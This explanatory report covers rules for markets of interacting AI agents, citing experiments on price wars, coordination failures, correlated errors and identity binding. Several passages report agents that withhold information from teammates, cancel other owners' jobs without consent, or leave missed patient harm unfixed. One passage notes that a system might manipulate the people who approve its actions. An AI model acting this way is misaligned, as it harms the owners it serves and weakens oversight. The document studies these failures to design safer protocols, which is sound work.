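# Designing the rules under which AI agents interact: what it can do about structural risk

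## What interaction rules are and what they are meant to change

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, messaging or booking, on behalf of a person or an organisation. When agents with different owners trade, negotiate or share a resource, they do so under rules that set who may take part, what each agent can send and do, what is recorded, and what follows from each action. These rules form an interaction protocol, and the protocol operator is whoever runs the registry, marketplace or ledger that applies it. Researchers in AI safety study these rules because a group of agents can cause harm even when each agent serves its owner acceptably well. Changing the rules may then reduce the harm more than improving the agents one at a time, which may do little.

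*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a marketplace of this kind. Five language-model agents each ran a firm selling the same good for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with 500 in cash, paid 1 per unit of stock and 2 a day in overheads, and set its own price. Each shopper looked at three firms and bought from the cheapest. An agent could win sales for its owner by charging slightly less than the others, and the agents undercut one another until prices fell below cost. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran every firm, 87% of the firms went bankrupt, and shoppers went from low prices to a monopoly that charged 3.42 times what the good cost. With OpenAI's GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt and the survivor charged 3.69 times cost.

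Karten and colleagues then varied the agents and the rules separately. They told three of the five firms to hold prices above cost whatever the others did. When shoppers still compared three firms, more than 80% of firms went bankrupt under either model. With the same mix of agents but each shopper seeing only one firm, 20% went bankrupt with Gemini and 13% with GPT. Even when all five firms were told to hold their prices, letting shoppers compare all five raised the bankruptcy rate to over 65% under either model.

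These numbers come from three runs per setting, so small differences mean nothing. The market is also not the whole cause, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through the basic version with no bankruptcies. An agent that keeps selling below cost is serving its owner badly, so part of the failure is ordinary bad pricing. Still, an operator can set how many prices a shopper sees, and here that rule had more effect than good conduct by three in five sellers. The drawback is that a shopper who sees only one firm cannot compare prices, and in the stable versions of the market, goods sold for 1.45 to 2.69 times what they cost the seller.

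### Structural risk

In 2019, most writing on AI risk dealt with misuse, where a person deliberately uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both approaches are limited to the last step in the causal chain, where one culprit, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, could have behaved differently. They argued that in many situations the risk would have been about the same even if that person had. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving. Structural risk, in this sense, is the risk of harm from the way many actors' incentives and actions combine, with no single actor or system clearly at fault.

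One example of structural risk is the death of a person hit by an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators treated it as an accident caused by the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but these pressures would have remained.

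*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe also co-wrote, sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The paper leaves these risks out of scope. Its summary says that each one often requires "a bespoke approach", and that an AI developer is badly placed to act because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. The fuller discussion later in the paper gives a somewhat different reason. People may first have to settle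 politically what counts as a solution, and a single technical fix for all or most of these problems is unlikely.

Both reasons are fair for Shah and colleagues' examples, which include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that keeps dictators in power, and a gradual passing of political and economic decisions to AI systems. No marketplace rule will fix those. But a market full of agents is a narrower case, and it already has an institution, the operator, that can refuse entry, keep records and charge fees. Designing "bespoke" solutions is the operator's job, so the need for them is a weak reason not to act.

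Structural risk is a loose category. Shah and colleagues also describe structural harms as slow enough to leave plenty of time for a response, which does not fit a market crash well. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a category made up of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The useful part for a designer is the thought experiment of changing one agent and seeing whether the harm goes away. When Karten and colleagues changed three agents in the price war, the harm remained.

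### Changing the game and leaving the players alone

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce an outcome the designer wants. Leonid Hurwicz began the theory in the 1960s, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson refined and applied it in the 1970s, according to the Mathematical Association of America (2007). The three won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Mechanism design is nicknamed "reverse game theory" because it starts from the play the designer wants and works back to the rules, whereas game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how people will play. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the same nickname when it applies the idea to AI agents.

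The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. One agent's payoffs look like this, with a last row for a change of rules:

| The agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
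|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |
| Defect and pay a fine of 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the fine, defecting pays exactly 1 more in either column. So both agents defect, and each ends up with 1 when 2 was on offer. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Now suppose the operator fines every defector 1.5. Cooperating pays better whatever the other agent does, both cooperate, and nobody ever pays the fine. The players want what they wanted before, a higher payoff. Only the game has changed. (A contract that both agents sign beforehand can do the same work.)

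Catching defectors is the hard part. If the operator detects a fraction *p* of defections and charges a fine *F*, an agent that cares about its average payoff expects to lose *pF* by defecting, and it cooperates only if *pF* is greater than 1. The fine must therefore exceed 2 if half of all defections go unnoticed, and 10 if nine in ten do. An agent that has less than the fine cannot pay it. This is why so much of protocol design concerns identities, records and deposits.

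Language models tend to play the dilemma the way the theory expects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments in which recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with reasoning switched on or off. Models also respond to rules. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) ran 33,924 games in which three agents chose how much of their own resources to contribute to a shared fund. When the fund fell short of its target, a rule determined which agents were eliminated. When Chen changed only that rule, keeping the agents, resources and targets the same, the average share of agents eliminated changed by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

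Payoffs alone don't determine how agents behave. A fine works only if the agent or its owner minds losing money, so *Institutional AI* goes too far in claiming that the right payoffs make good behaviour an agent's best response regardless of its internal preferences. Behaviour also depends on what the agents know about a rule, so what an operator discloses about it is in effect part of the rule. In one of Chen's tests, on OpenAI's gpt-5.1, the text of the rule either named the agent that would bear the loss or kept it anonymous, with identical payoffs. Naming the agent raised the rate of targeted elimination from 22% to 81%. Over repeated rounds the anonymity wore off, because the agents worked out the hidden rule from who had dropped out.

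A more basic limit is that rules can respond only to what somebody can observe. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, describe two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can forbid an agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can verify effort, both agents may still settle for low effort. Huang and colleagues prove that when rules cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents fall short of the best outcome under every available rule. The proof depends heavily on the premise that in some of those situations the best outcome is not an equilibrium under any available rule. They grant that the premise fails if contracts can cover everything or if payments tied to the right outcome have no upper limit, but few real marketplaces meet either condition. They propose building agents that put some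 weight on the welfare of others, which changes the agents rather than the rules.

### How agents talk and what pays

Engineers also use the word "protocol" in a more limited sense, for standards that fix the form of a message. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, is a standard for messages between agents. An agent can use A2A to offer a price, but other rules determine whether the offer is binding, who is told if the seller doesn't deliver, and what the seller then loses. Two agents that follow a message standard correctly can therefore still face payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

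Message standards do affect risk indirectly, because more agents interact when it is easier to connect them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, take the arrival of MCP and A2A as a sign that an agent economy is forming that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated traders are thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse, but with damage that spreads to ordinary commerce. How open the agent economy is depends on everyone's combined choices, so no single firm can close it off. A firm can adopt a message standard simply because it is convenient, but nothing so far makes firms act together to put up barriers against contagion.

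### The fullest proposal: *Distributional AGI Safety*

Three months later, an overlapping group at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the most complete plan so far for rules of this kind. It starts from the possibility that AGI will first appear as a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth coordinate the work and write the report. Together they can do work that none of them could do alone, and a test of any single agent would miss this ability.

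The plan has four layers. The first, market design, covers the rules and incentives under which agents deal with one another. The second, baseline agent safety, requires each agent entering the market to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and be aligned in its own right. The third is monitoring and oversight, in which people and software watch the market for problems that the rules' designers did not foresee. The fourth, regulation, adds measures that have to come from outside the market, such as legal liability, insurance and international agreements.

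The market-design layer has ten parts, and about half of them help make penalties like the fine in the dilemma work. Every agent has a lasting cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, a reputation that governs what it may do, and a registered role that limits its access. A tamper-proof ledger records its actions. Incentives reward safe conduct and charge agents for burdens they put on others, for instance by filling a shared database with near-duplicates. Smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment when a condition holds, withhold it if the work breaks the agreed limits. The remaining parts are more like safety equipment: circuit breakers slow or halt activity when it spikes, gated sandboxes separate the market from the open internet, filters clean shared data of hidden instructions meant to hijack agents, and capability caps are intended to stop a group of agents from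 rapidly making itself more powerful.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a population of interacting agents may be "a more governable substrate" than one powerful system. To make a single system safe, developers have to get its internal reasoning right, and that reasoning is opaque to them. Agents in a market have to deal with one another through messages, payments and requests for access, and an operator can regulate these exchanges by logging, pricing, delaying or refusing them.

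This holds only to the extent that the traffic passes through the operator's channels and somebody can understand it, and neither is guaranteed. The agents are still opaque inside, and the second layer requires each of them to be aligned anyway, so the original problem remains, though perhaps in smaller pieces. Even an operator who can see everything may lack control. With a complete log of the price war in *Agent Bazaar*, an operator could follow every step of the collapse and might still not know which rule to change.

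Several imperfect layers of defence add up to a strong one only if they tend to fail at different times, as Tomašev and colleagues say. Yet they also expect that agents may be copies of a single model, and they count this as an advantage because copies have fewer conflicts with one another. Copies also share weaknesses, so if the agents, the AI judges that check their contracts and the monitoring software all run on the same model, one trick may get past all of them. The plan has not been tested, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its measures still need developing.

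### The suspicion that risk only moves

Even if every one of these mechanisms works, they may not reduce overall risk. Rules that make one marketplace safe may push bad dealing to places without rules. They may also make the market so dependent on its operator that the operator's failure becomes the new danger. A central clearing house, for example, protects traders from each other's defaults, but its own failure would threaten all of them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their own plan. An agent market has economic value only if it can affect the outside world, and every channel through which it does so can also let harm out. The people who approve important actions may not keep up with the volume, and a capable system might try to overwhelm or manipulate them. Anyone who captured the central machinery could disable the safeguards or use them to cause harm.

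Leverage is the amount by which a rule change reduces total expected harm, counted over everyone affected. Relocation occurs when a rule change reduces harm where the rules apply but increases it elsewhere, offsetting some or all of the reduction. If a new rule cuts expected harm inside a marketplace by 10 and adds 4 outside it, then 4 has moved and the leverage is 6. If it adds 10 outside, the leverage is zero. A rule that relocates some harm can therefore still reduce the total, but the marketplace's operator cannot determine whether it does from its own records alone.

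Chen's games give the sceptic some support, though less than Chen's summary suggests. Chen expects each rule to fix one problem and create another. If nobody drops out until the last round, agents hold back and hope that others will contribute. Under a random draw, contributing doesn't protect an agent. Under a vote, agents save their resources to bargain with. If the poorest agent drops out, the others can gain by letting the fund fail, and if the richest does, agents put their effort into not being the richest. In the actual games, however, five of the seven models, all of them small, lost almost no agents when elimination waited until the end, and for them that rule was better than the rest. The two larger models, gpt-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost 23% and 41% of their agents under the same rule, and Gemini 3 Pro lost only 9% when the richest agent dropped out. A designer who had tested the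 rule only on the small models would not have foreseen the larger models' losses.

### Three questions for any change of rules

Anyone judging a rule change can ask whether harm fell for everyone affected, what new dependence the change created, and whether the gain would last if agents left or the operator failed.

Harm to everyone is hard to count. The payoff table for the dilemma covers only the two players. If they are rival shops, and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, then a rule that makes them cooperate takes money from customers, who are not in the table. People inside the market may also not know they have lost. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the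 stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so an operator who relied on complaints would have missed the difference.

The new dependence a rule creates is easy to overlook because it is part of the remedy. A fine requires someone to detect defection and someone to collect the money. For work too complex for a simple program to check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges, which they say should come from independent bodies and would need protection from manipulation. The rule then depends on each of these additions, any of which could fail or be attacked.

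Whether a gain lasts without the operator depends on the game. Without the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator again gets 3 instead of 2, so cooperation should break down. In a game where a lone defector gets only 1.5 even without a fine, two cooperators get 2 each and have no reason to switch. Two defectors get 1 each, but neither will switch alone because that would bring it 0. Such agents might need an operator only to move them from the bad equilibrium to the good one. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a study of artificial learning agents, cooperation likewise stayed stable in certain games after the researchers turned off the planning agent that had promoted it. Agents leaving the marketplace are a harder problem, because the owners with the most to gain from defecting have the most reason to move their agents to a marketplace that does not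 fine them.

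## Finding out why a group of agents does badly

An operator whose marketplace is doing badly has to find the cause before choosing a rule. The cause may be conflicting incentives, failed coordination or shared error. A fine can stop agents that gain by defecting, but it doesn't help agents that would have cooperated if they had read each other's messages.

### How to recognise each cause

Incentives conflict when an agent gains by doing something that harms the group. The test is whether one agent would lose by switching to the behaviour the group needs while the others carried on as before. In the *Agent Bazaar* price war, a shop that raised its price alone would have lost customers to cheaper rivals, so incentives were at least part of the problem.

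Coordination fails when the agents gain nothing from the bad result but miss messages, duplicate work or wait for someone else to act. The sign is that a single agent with the same tools and all the team's information does much better than the team. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) traces such losses in pairs of agents to particular stages of their conversation, such as asking for missing information and using the answer.

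A shared error occurs when many agents make the same mistake, usually because they run on the same model or read the same data. It shows up as failures that come in bunches. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. The copies tended to be all right or all wrong together. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help.

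Clustered failures can mislead, because independent agents also tend to fail together on hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of "too much" agreement depends on what the analyst thinks independence would look like, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Analysts can account for difficulty. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy predicted, while two smaller models showed no excess. Analysts can also change what the agents share and see whether their failures become less clustered. In Begin and colleagues' tests, the correlation between two agents' errors was 0.68 when they ran on the same model and 0.40 when they ran on different ones. Some overlap therefore remains across models, and *Inferred Generative-Process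 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging a system's diversity by counting its suppliers.

An agent that fails to help may be unwilling or unable, and the two look the same from outside. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes them. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required information held by other agents. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. In one version, software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask and submit their work. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output when the agents did both, 15% when software made the requests, and 95% when software answered them. So o3 could do the work but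 was withholding information, although it gained nothing by this. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled its output.

The test gives less clear results for other models. The smaller o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Its response rate in the ordinary game had been 95%, so the many automatic requests may have changed how it behaved. GPT-5-mini also seemed unwilling, but a plain instruction to ask for what it needed, send when asked and submit at once raised its output by 99%, more than the bonus did (75%). These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. An operator can use the test to narrow down the causes, but still has to try the remedy.

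### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) made the single-agent comparison in 77 scenarios where several people's agents draw on one resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent that acts for everybody, with teams in which each person has a separate agent. The agents in some teams could message each other, but those in the others, the silent teams, could not. The experiments covered four environments, each with up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba. Most scenarios ran 20 times in each arrangement.

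The table gives the results for the two Claude models. The teams in it are those that could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | What the score counts | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
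| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |
| Group meal order or trip booking | Orders that honour one member's particular request | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

The budget task shows most clearly how a team can fail without anyone doing anything wrong. Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs queued for the night, and their shared allowance of model output is too small to finish them all. In one scenario, four researchers' 92 jobs need 288 million tokens (the units in which models produce text), and the allowance is 100 million. One researcher needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while another has told her agent that Friday would be fine. The jobs start automatically and run side by side, so unless agents cancel some early, the allowance runs out when the jobs are roughly a third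 done and almost none have finished. Teams of Opus 5 agents reached 7% of the optimum without messages and 30% with them, still less than half of the coordinator's 64%.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Larger teams also scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and spending on jobs that never finished. However, the scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size alone may not explain these results.

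The coordinator comparison cannot by itself distinguish failed coordination from conflicting incentives, because putting one agent in charge removes both. The idle agents suggest failed coordination, since an agent that does nothing gains nothing for its owner. Other behaviour looks more like the result of conflicting incentives. The platform let any agent cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator who blocked it would protect the owners of the affected jobs but might well lower the total score.

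In the clinic, each of the 17 to 52 callers had an agent, and the calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking the person who lost it. Sometimes the relevant facts arrived in separate calls. For example, a man on warfarin calls to move next week's blood test, and an hour later his daughter mentions in passing that he has started an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean he needs the test today. GPT-5.6-sol teams scored 93% when all the facts came in one call but 57% when they were scattered, while the coordinator scored 97% and 93%.

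Missing information explained only part of the failures. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time in the scattered scenarios, at least one agent held every relevant fact by the end of the run. Agents often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. More messaging didn't generally help either. Silent teams, which could still read the shared calendar and patient notes, matched or beat the messaging teams for four of the five models (81.0% against 69.5% with Opus 5). The design somewhat favored the coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues had selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%.

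The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason. In one, a man with coeliac disease asks his colleagues not to spend the dinner budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes will do. In 94–99% of the orders that teams placed, the agent placing the order either represented the person who made the request or had been sent it. But the request was in that agent's working text in only 47–67% of orders, because an agent could check out before its messages came in. Teams followed the request in 56–68% of orders when the agent had it in view and in 19–36% when it did not.

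### Leaving safety to somebody else

Agents that share one goal can also fail as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Either one agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

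With the Mythos Preview model, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task is a good guide to how its teams will behave on another.

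To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that patients were being missed, and whether those who noticed tried to fix the problem, left it to a colleague, explained it away or said nothing. The model had to support each positive mark with an exact quotation. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested less often than the single agent, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference was only 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing.

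This is good evidence, though not proof, of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others because others are there. The agents chose for themselves whether to test, so something else about a run could affect both the testing and the result. In the news task the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. Developers also often want an agent to stay within its assigned job. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related decline in groups of agents and finds it steeper when they all come from one model family, so failed coordination and shared error may make each other worse.

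Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably close the sepsis gap. The researchers tried code reviews by dedicated reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. They told every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety. They told coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

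Making one of the eight coders a safety lead did better, adding 26 points on average. The lead had a duty to make the whole system safe and permission to change any file. Most of the gain was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing. When all the coders were given responsibility, they had the same freedom to fix one another's work, which suggests that naming one agent made the difference. A safety specification, which the manager wrote and gave to every coder before the work began, added 15 points. It barely changed how often agents tested or noticed harm, and probably worked by making each coder more cautious in its own part. The lead and the specification together added 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought sepsis teams into the single agent's range. In the news task, the lead alone did almost nothing, but the combination closed about two thirds of the gap.

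All of this assumes that the single agent's choice was right. Catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients and spending more money. A hospital could in principle prefer the team's balance, though few would when missed cases are described as fatal.

### Everyone choosing the same server

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied a case where every agent acts on correct information and the group still wastes capacity. Sixteen agents, each with one job and a deadline, chose between two simulated servers. The larger server had failed and then recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs were left with one round to go. The larger server could take six and the smaller one two, so eight could finish. The agents then saw a record of a successful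 request at the larger server. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests there, and about six jobs finished while the smaller server went unused. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

Selfishness does not explain the crowding. When all nine agents choose the larger server, each has a six-in-nine chance of success, but an agent that switched alone to the smaller one would be certain to succeed. Self-interested agents who knew the numbers would each pick the larger server with probability 0.81 and finish 7.29 jobs on average. If all nine chose independently with the same probability, they could finish at most 7.40 on average. Of the two jobs lost, about 0.1 is therefore due to self-interest, 0.6 to having nobody to assign the work, and 1.3 to agents responding to the same text in the same way.

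To check this, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents random numbers without saying what they were for. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.12 jobs. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one, Sol finished 7.25. The overall share of requests going to each server hardly changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group no longer all choosing the same server. Gemini improved from 5.50 to 7.25. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers and GPT-6 Luna hardly did, so an operator would need to test this remedy on the models that use the service. Telling agents how many others were competing did not remove the crowding in either Haiku or Luna.

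Crowding does no harm if the favoured server can handle it. Suppose *n* jobs are waiting, the favoured server takes *a* per round, the other takes *b*, and *h* rounds remain. If everyone crowds onto the favoured server, the number of jobs lost needlessly is

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*).

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the loss from identical behaviour is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. With six jobs waiting, or with a second round to go, the loss is zero. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly in every setting tested. An operator can do this calculation before deciding whether identical behaviour is a problem.

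### Changing the protocol, the roles or the instructions

The remedies in these experiments change the protocol, the roles or the instructions. Changing the protocol alters what the platform allows or delivers. Changing the roles gives one agent a job or a power that the others lack. Changing the instructions alters only the text that agents read.

For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues changed the protocol so that the platform refused a checkout until the agent placing the order had read its pending messages. They tested this on orders that had previously failed. When rerun without the change, 45.5% of these orders succeeded with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, because the agents' behaviour varies from run to run. With the change, 73.1% and 62.3% succeeded. Adding notes to each line of the order and a sign-off from each person's own agent raised the rates to 78.9% and 72.0%, although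 the extra gain could be due to chance.

They also tried to get the same behaviour with house rules that told agents not to check out early or change other people's items without asking. In fresh runs, success rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the rates with the coordinator. Agents can disregard a house rule, unlike a refused checkout, and in 73% of the Opus 5 runs some agent still made a change that went against the request. The two experiments used different sets of runs, so the sizes of their effects are not directly comparable.

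Appointing a lead worked well for the computing budget. The lead had no jobs of its own, and either had sole power to change jobs or could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the optimum. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out fixed 47.4% of failed orders with Opus 5, about the same as running them again unchanged. In the hardest code-merging scenario, a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. A lead can settle priorities that nobody else is settling, but it doesn't help if it hasn't read the request or doesn't know what matters most.

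Success in that scenario depended mostly on knowing what mattered. Opus 5 agents that received the release manager's order of priority reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents with the same list reached only 67%, but they reached 95% when also told to drop the lowest-priority item at once. These figures are rough because each comes from about five runs.

Instructions had their largest success in the clinic. Agents received three: don't offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even when somebody else supplies it, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator did not get the instructions. The researchers tested the instructions on the same scenarios in which they had studied the failures, so a different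 clinic might gain less. Instructions are easy to add, but they have to supply what the agents lack. In the server experiment, 69 words explaining that a failed server could recover cut GPT-6 Luna's missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8% in one version of the task. A reminder of similar length about rules the agents already had cut them only to 51.6%.

Rules that direct only some agents can make a group do worse. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with low random numbers to use the smaller server and let the rest choose. Haiku's groups finished 7.33 jobs, up from 6.00, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the agents free to choose also went to the smaller server. A rule that assigned every agent to a server gave 7.46 finished jobs with Haiku and Sol.

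### Whether to have fewer agents

Taken at face value, the coordinator results suggest that an operator should sometimes merge agents instead of writing rules for them. A single coordinator can't miss messages from other agents or get stuck waiting for them. Merging may be sensible inside one company, where the researchers sharing a budget ultimately want the same thing. Teams with good instructions or a well-briefed lead sometimes beat the coordinator, so the evidence doesn't show that one agent is always best. But the coordinator never got the same help in these experiments, so it's still unclear how far separate agents can catch up.

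Merging the agents into one has drawbacks that the scores don't measure. The scores count total value, using weights that the researchers chose, and a person whose job ranks low may get nothing and have no agent to argue for them. One version of the lead's brief included the words "a zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome". Whoever writes such a brief decides whose work matters. The coordinator also has to see everyone's information, which in the group dinner included notes about each person's health. Its mistakes affect everyone at once, and the Sonnet 5 coordinator reached only 32% of the optimum on the budget task. Merging therefore moves some of the risk from the interactions between agents to the one agent that replaces them. It is even harder to justify where interests are opposed, because one agent acting for both a buyer and a seller would choose how much each of them gains.

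A compromise is to let people keep their own agents and centralise only the decision that depends on seeing the whole system. For the servers, Ezaki and colleagues propose comparing a coordinating AI with a simple scheduling program that has the same information. Such a scheduler needs only the number of waiting jobs and the capacity of each server, so it doesn't have to read anyone's private notes, and an operator could easily check its decisions.

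The computing budget is harder, because whoever divides it must learn from the owners how much each job matters. In *Worse Together*, the researchers wrote the owners' messages, and an owner whose work could wait said so. Real owners who knew that urgent jobs ran first would have a reason to call all their jobs urgent. Fixing the coordination problem would then create a conflict of incentives.

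## Tying agents to lasting identities and accountable owners

An operator can penalise an owner who calls every job urgent, or a seller who takes payment and delivers nothing, only if it recognises them the next time. Fines, bans and reputations work only if wrongdoers can't easily drop their identities. Identity binding means tying an agent's actions to a lasting identifier and, in stronger forms, to a legally accountable owner. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term only for the stronger forms, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road.

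### From a key to a legal owner

The weakest identity is a cryptographic key. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the same key signed them all. This doesn't reveal who holds the key or which model is using it today. Nobody can revoke the key. Others can refuse to deal with an agent that uses it, but keys are almost free to create, so the holder can discard it and make another.

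A signature also doesn't rule out all impersonation. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, describe three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in a trusted issuer's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections address the first, and the issuer's signature addresses the second. Countering the third requires binding the ID to what the agent sends, perhaps by adapting the standards that record where digital content came from.

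A registry entry adds a record that others can look up, such as which key controls the agent and what services it offers. It proves that the agent's name is unique within the registry. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only inside one service, from global ones, which work across the internet. A shop that blocks a misbehaving agent's login token has used a local identifier, so the next shop learns nothing from the block. Registering an agent is cheap, costing roughly 3 to 13 cents in the prototype that Zhang, Luo and Kate built on the Ethereum blockchain in *AgentValve* (2026). The operator of a central directory can remove an agent, but a registry that anyone may join without permission usually has no operator who can do this.

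A stake is money that an agent deposits and loses if it breaks the rules. It shows that somebody has something to lose, even if nobody knows who. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent pay a bond into escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the bond would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The owner gives up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere, and whoever rules on the breach has the power to take the bond.

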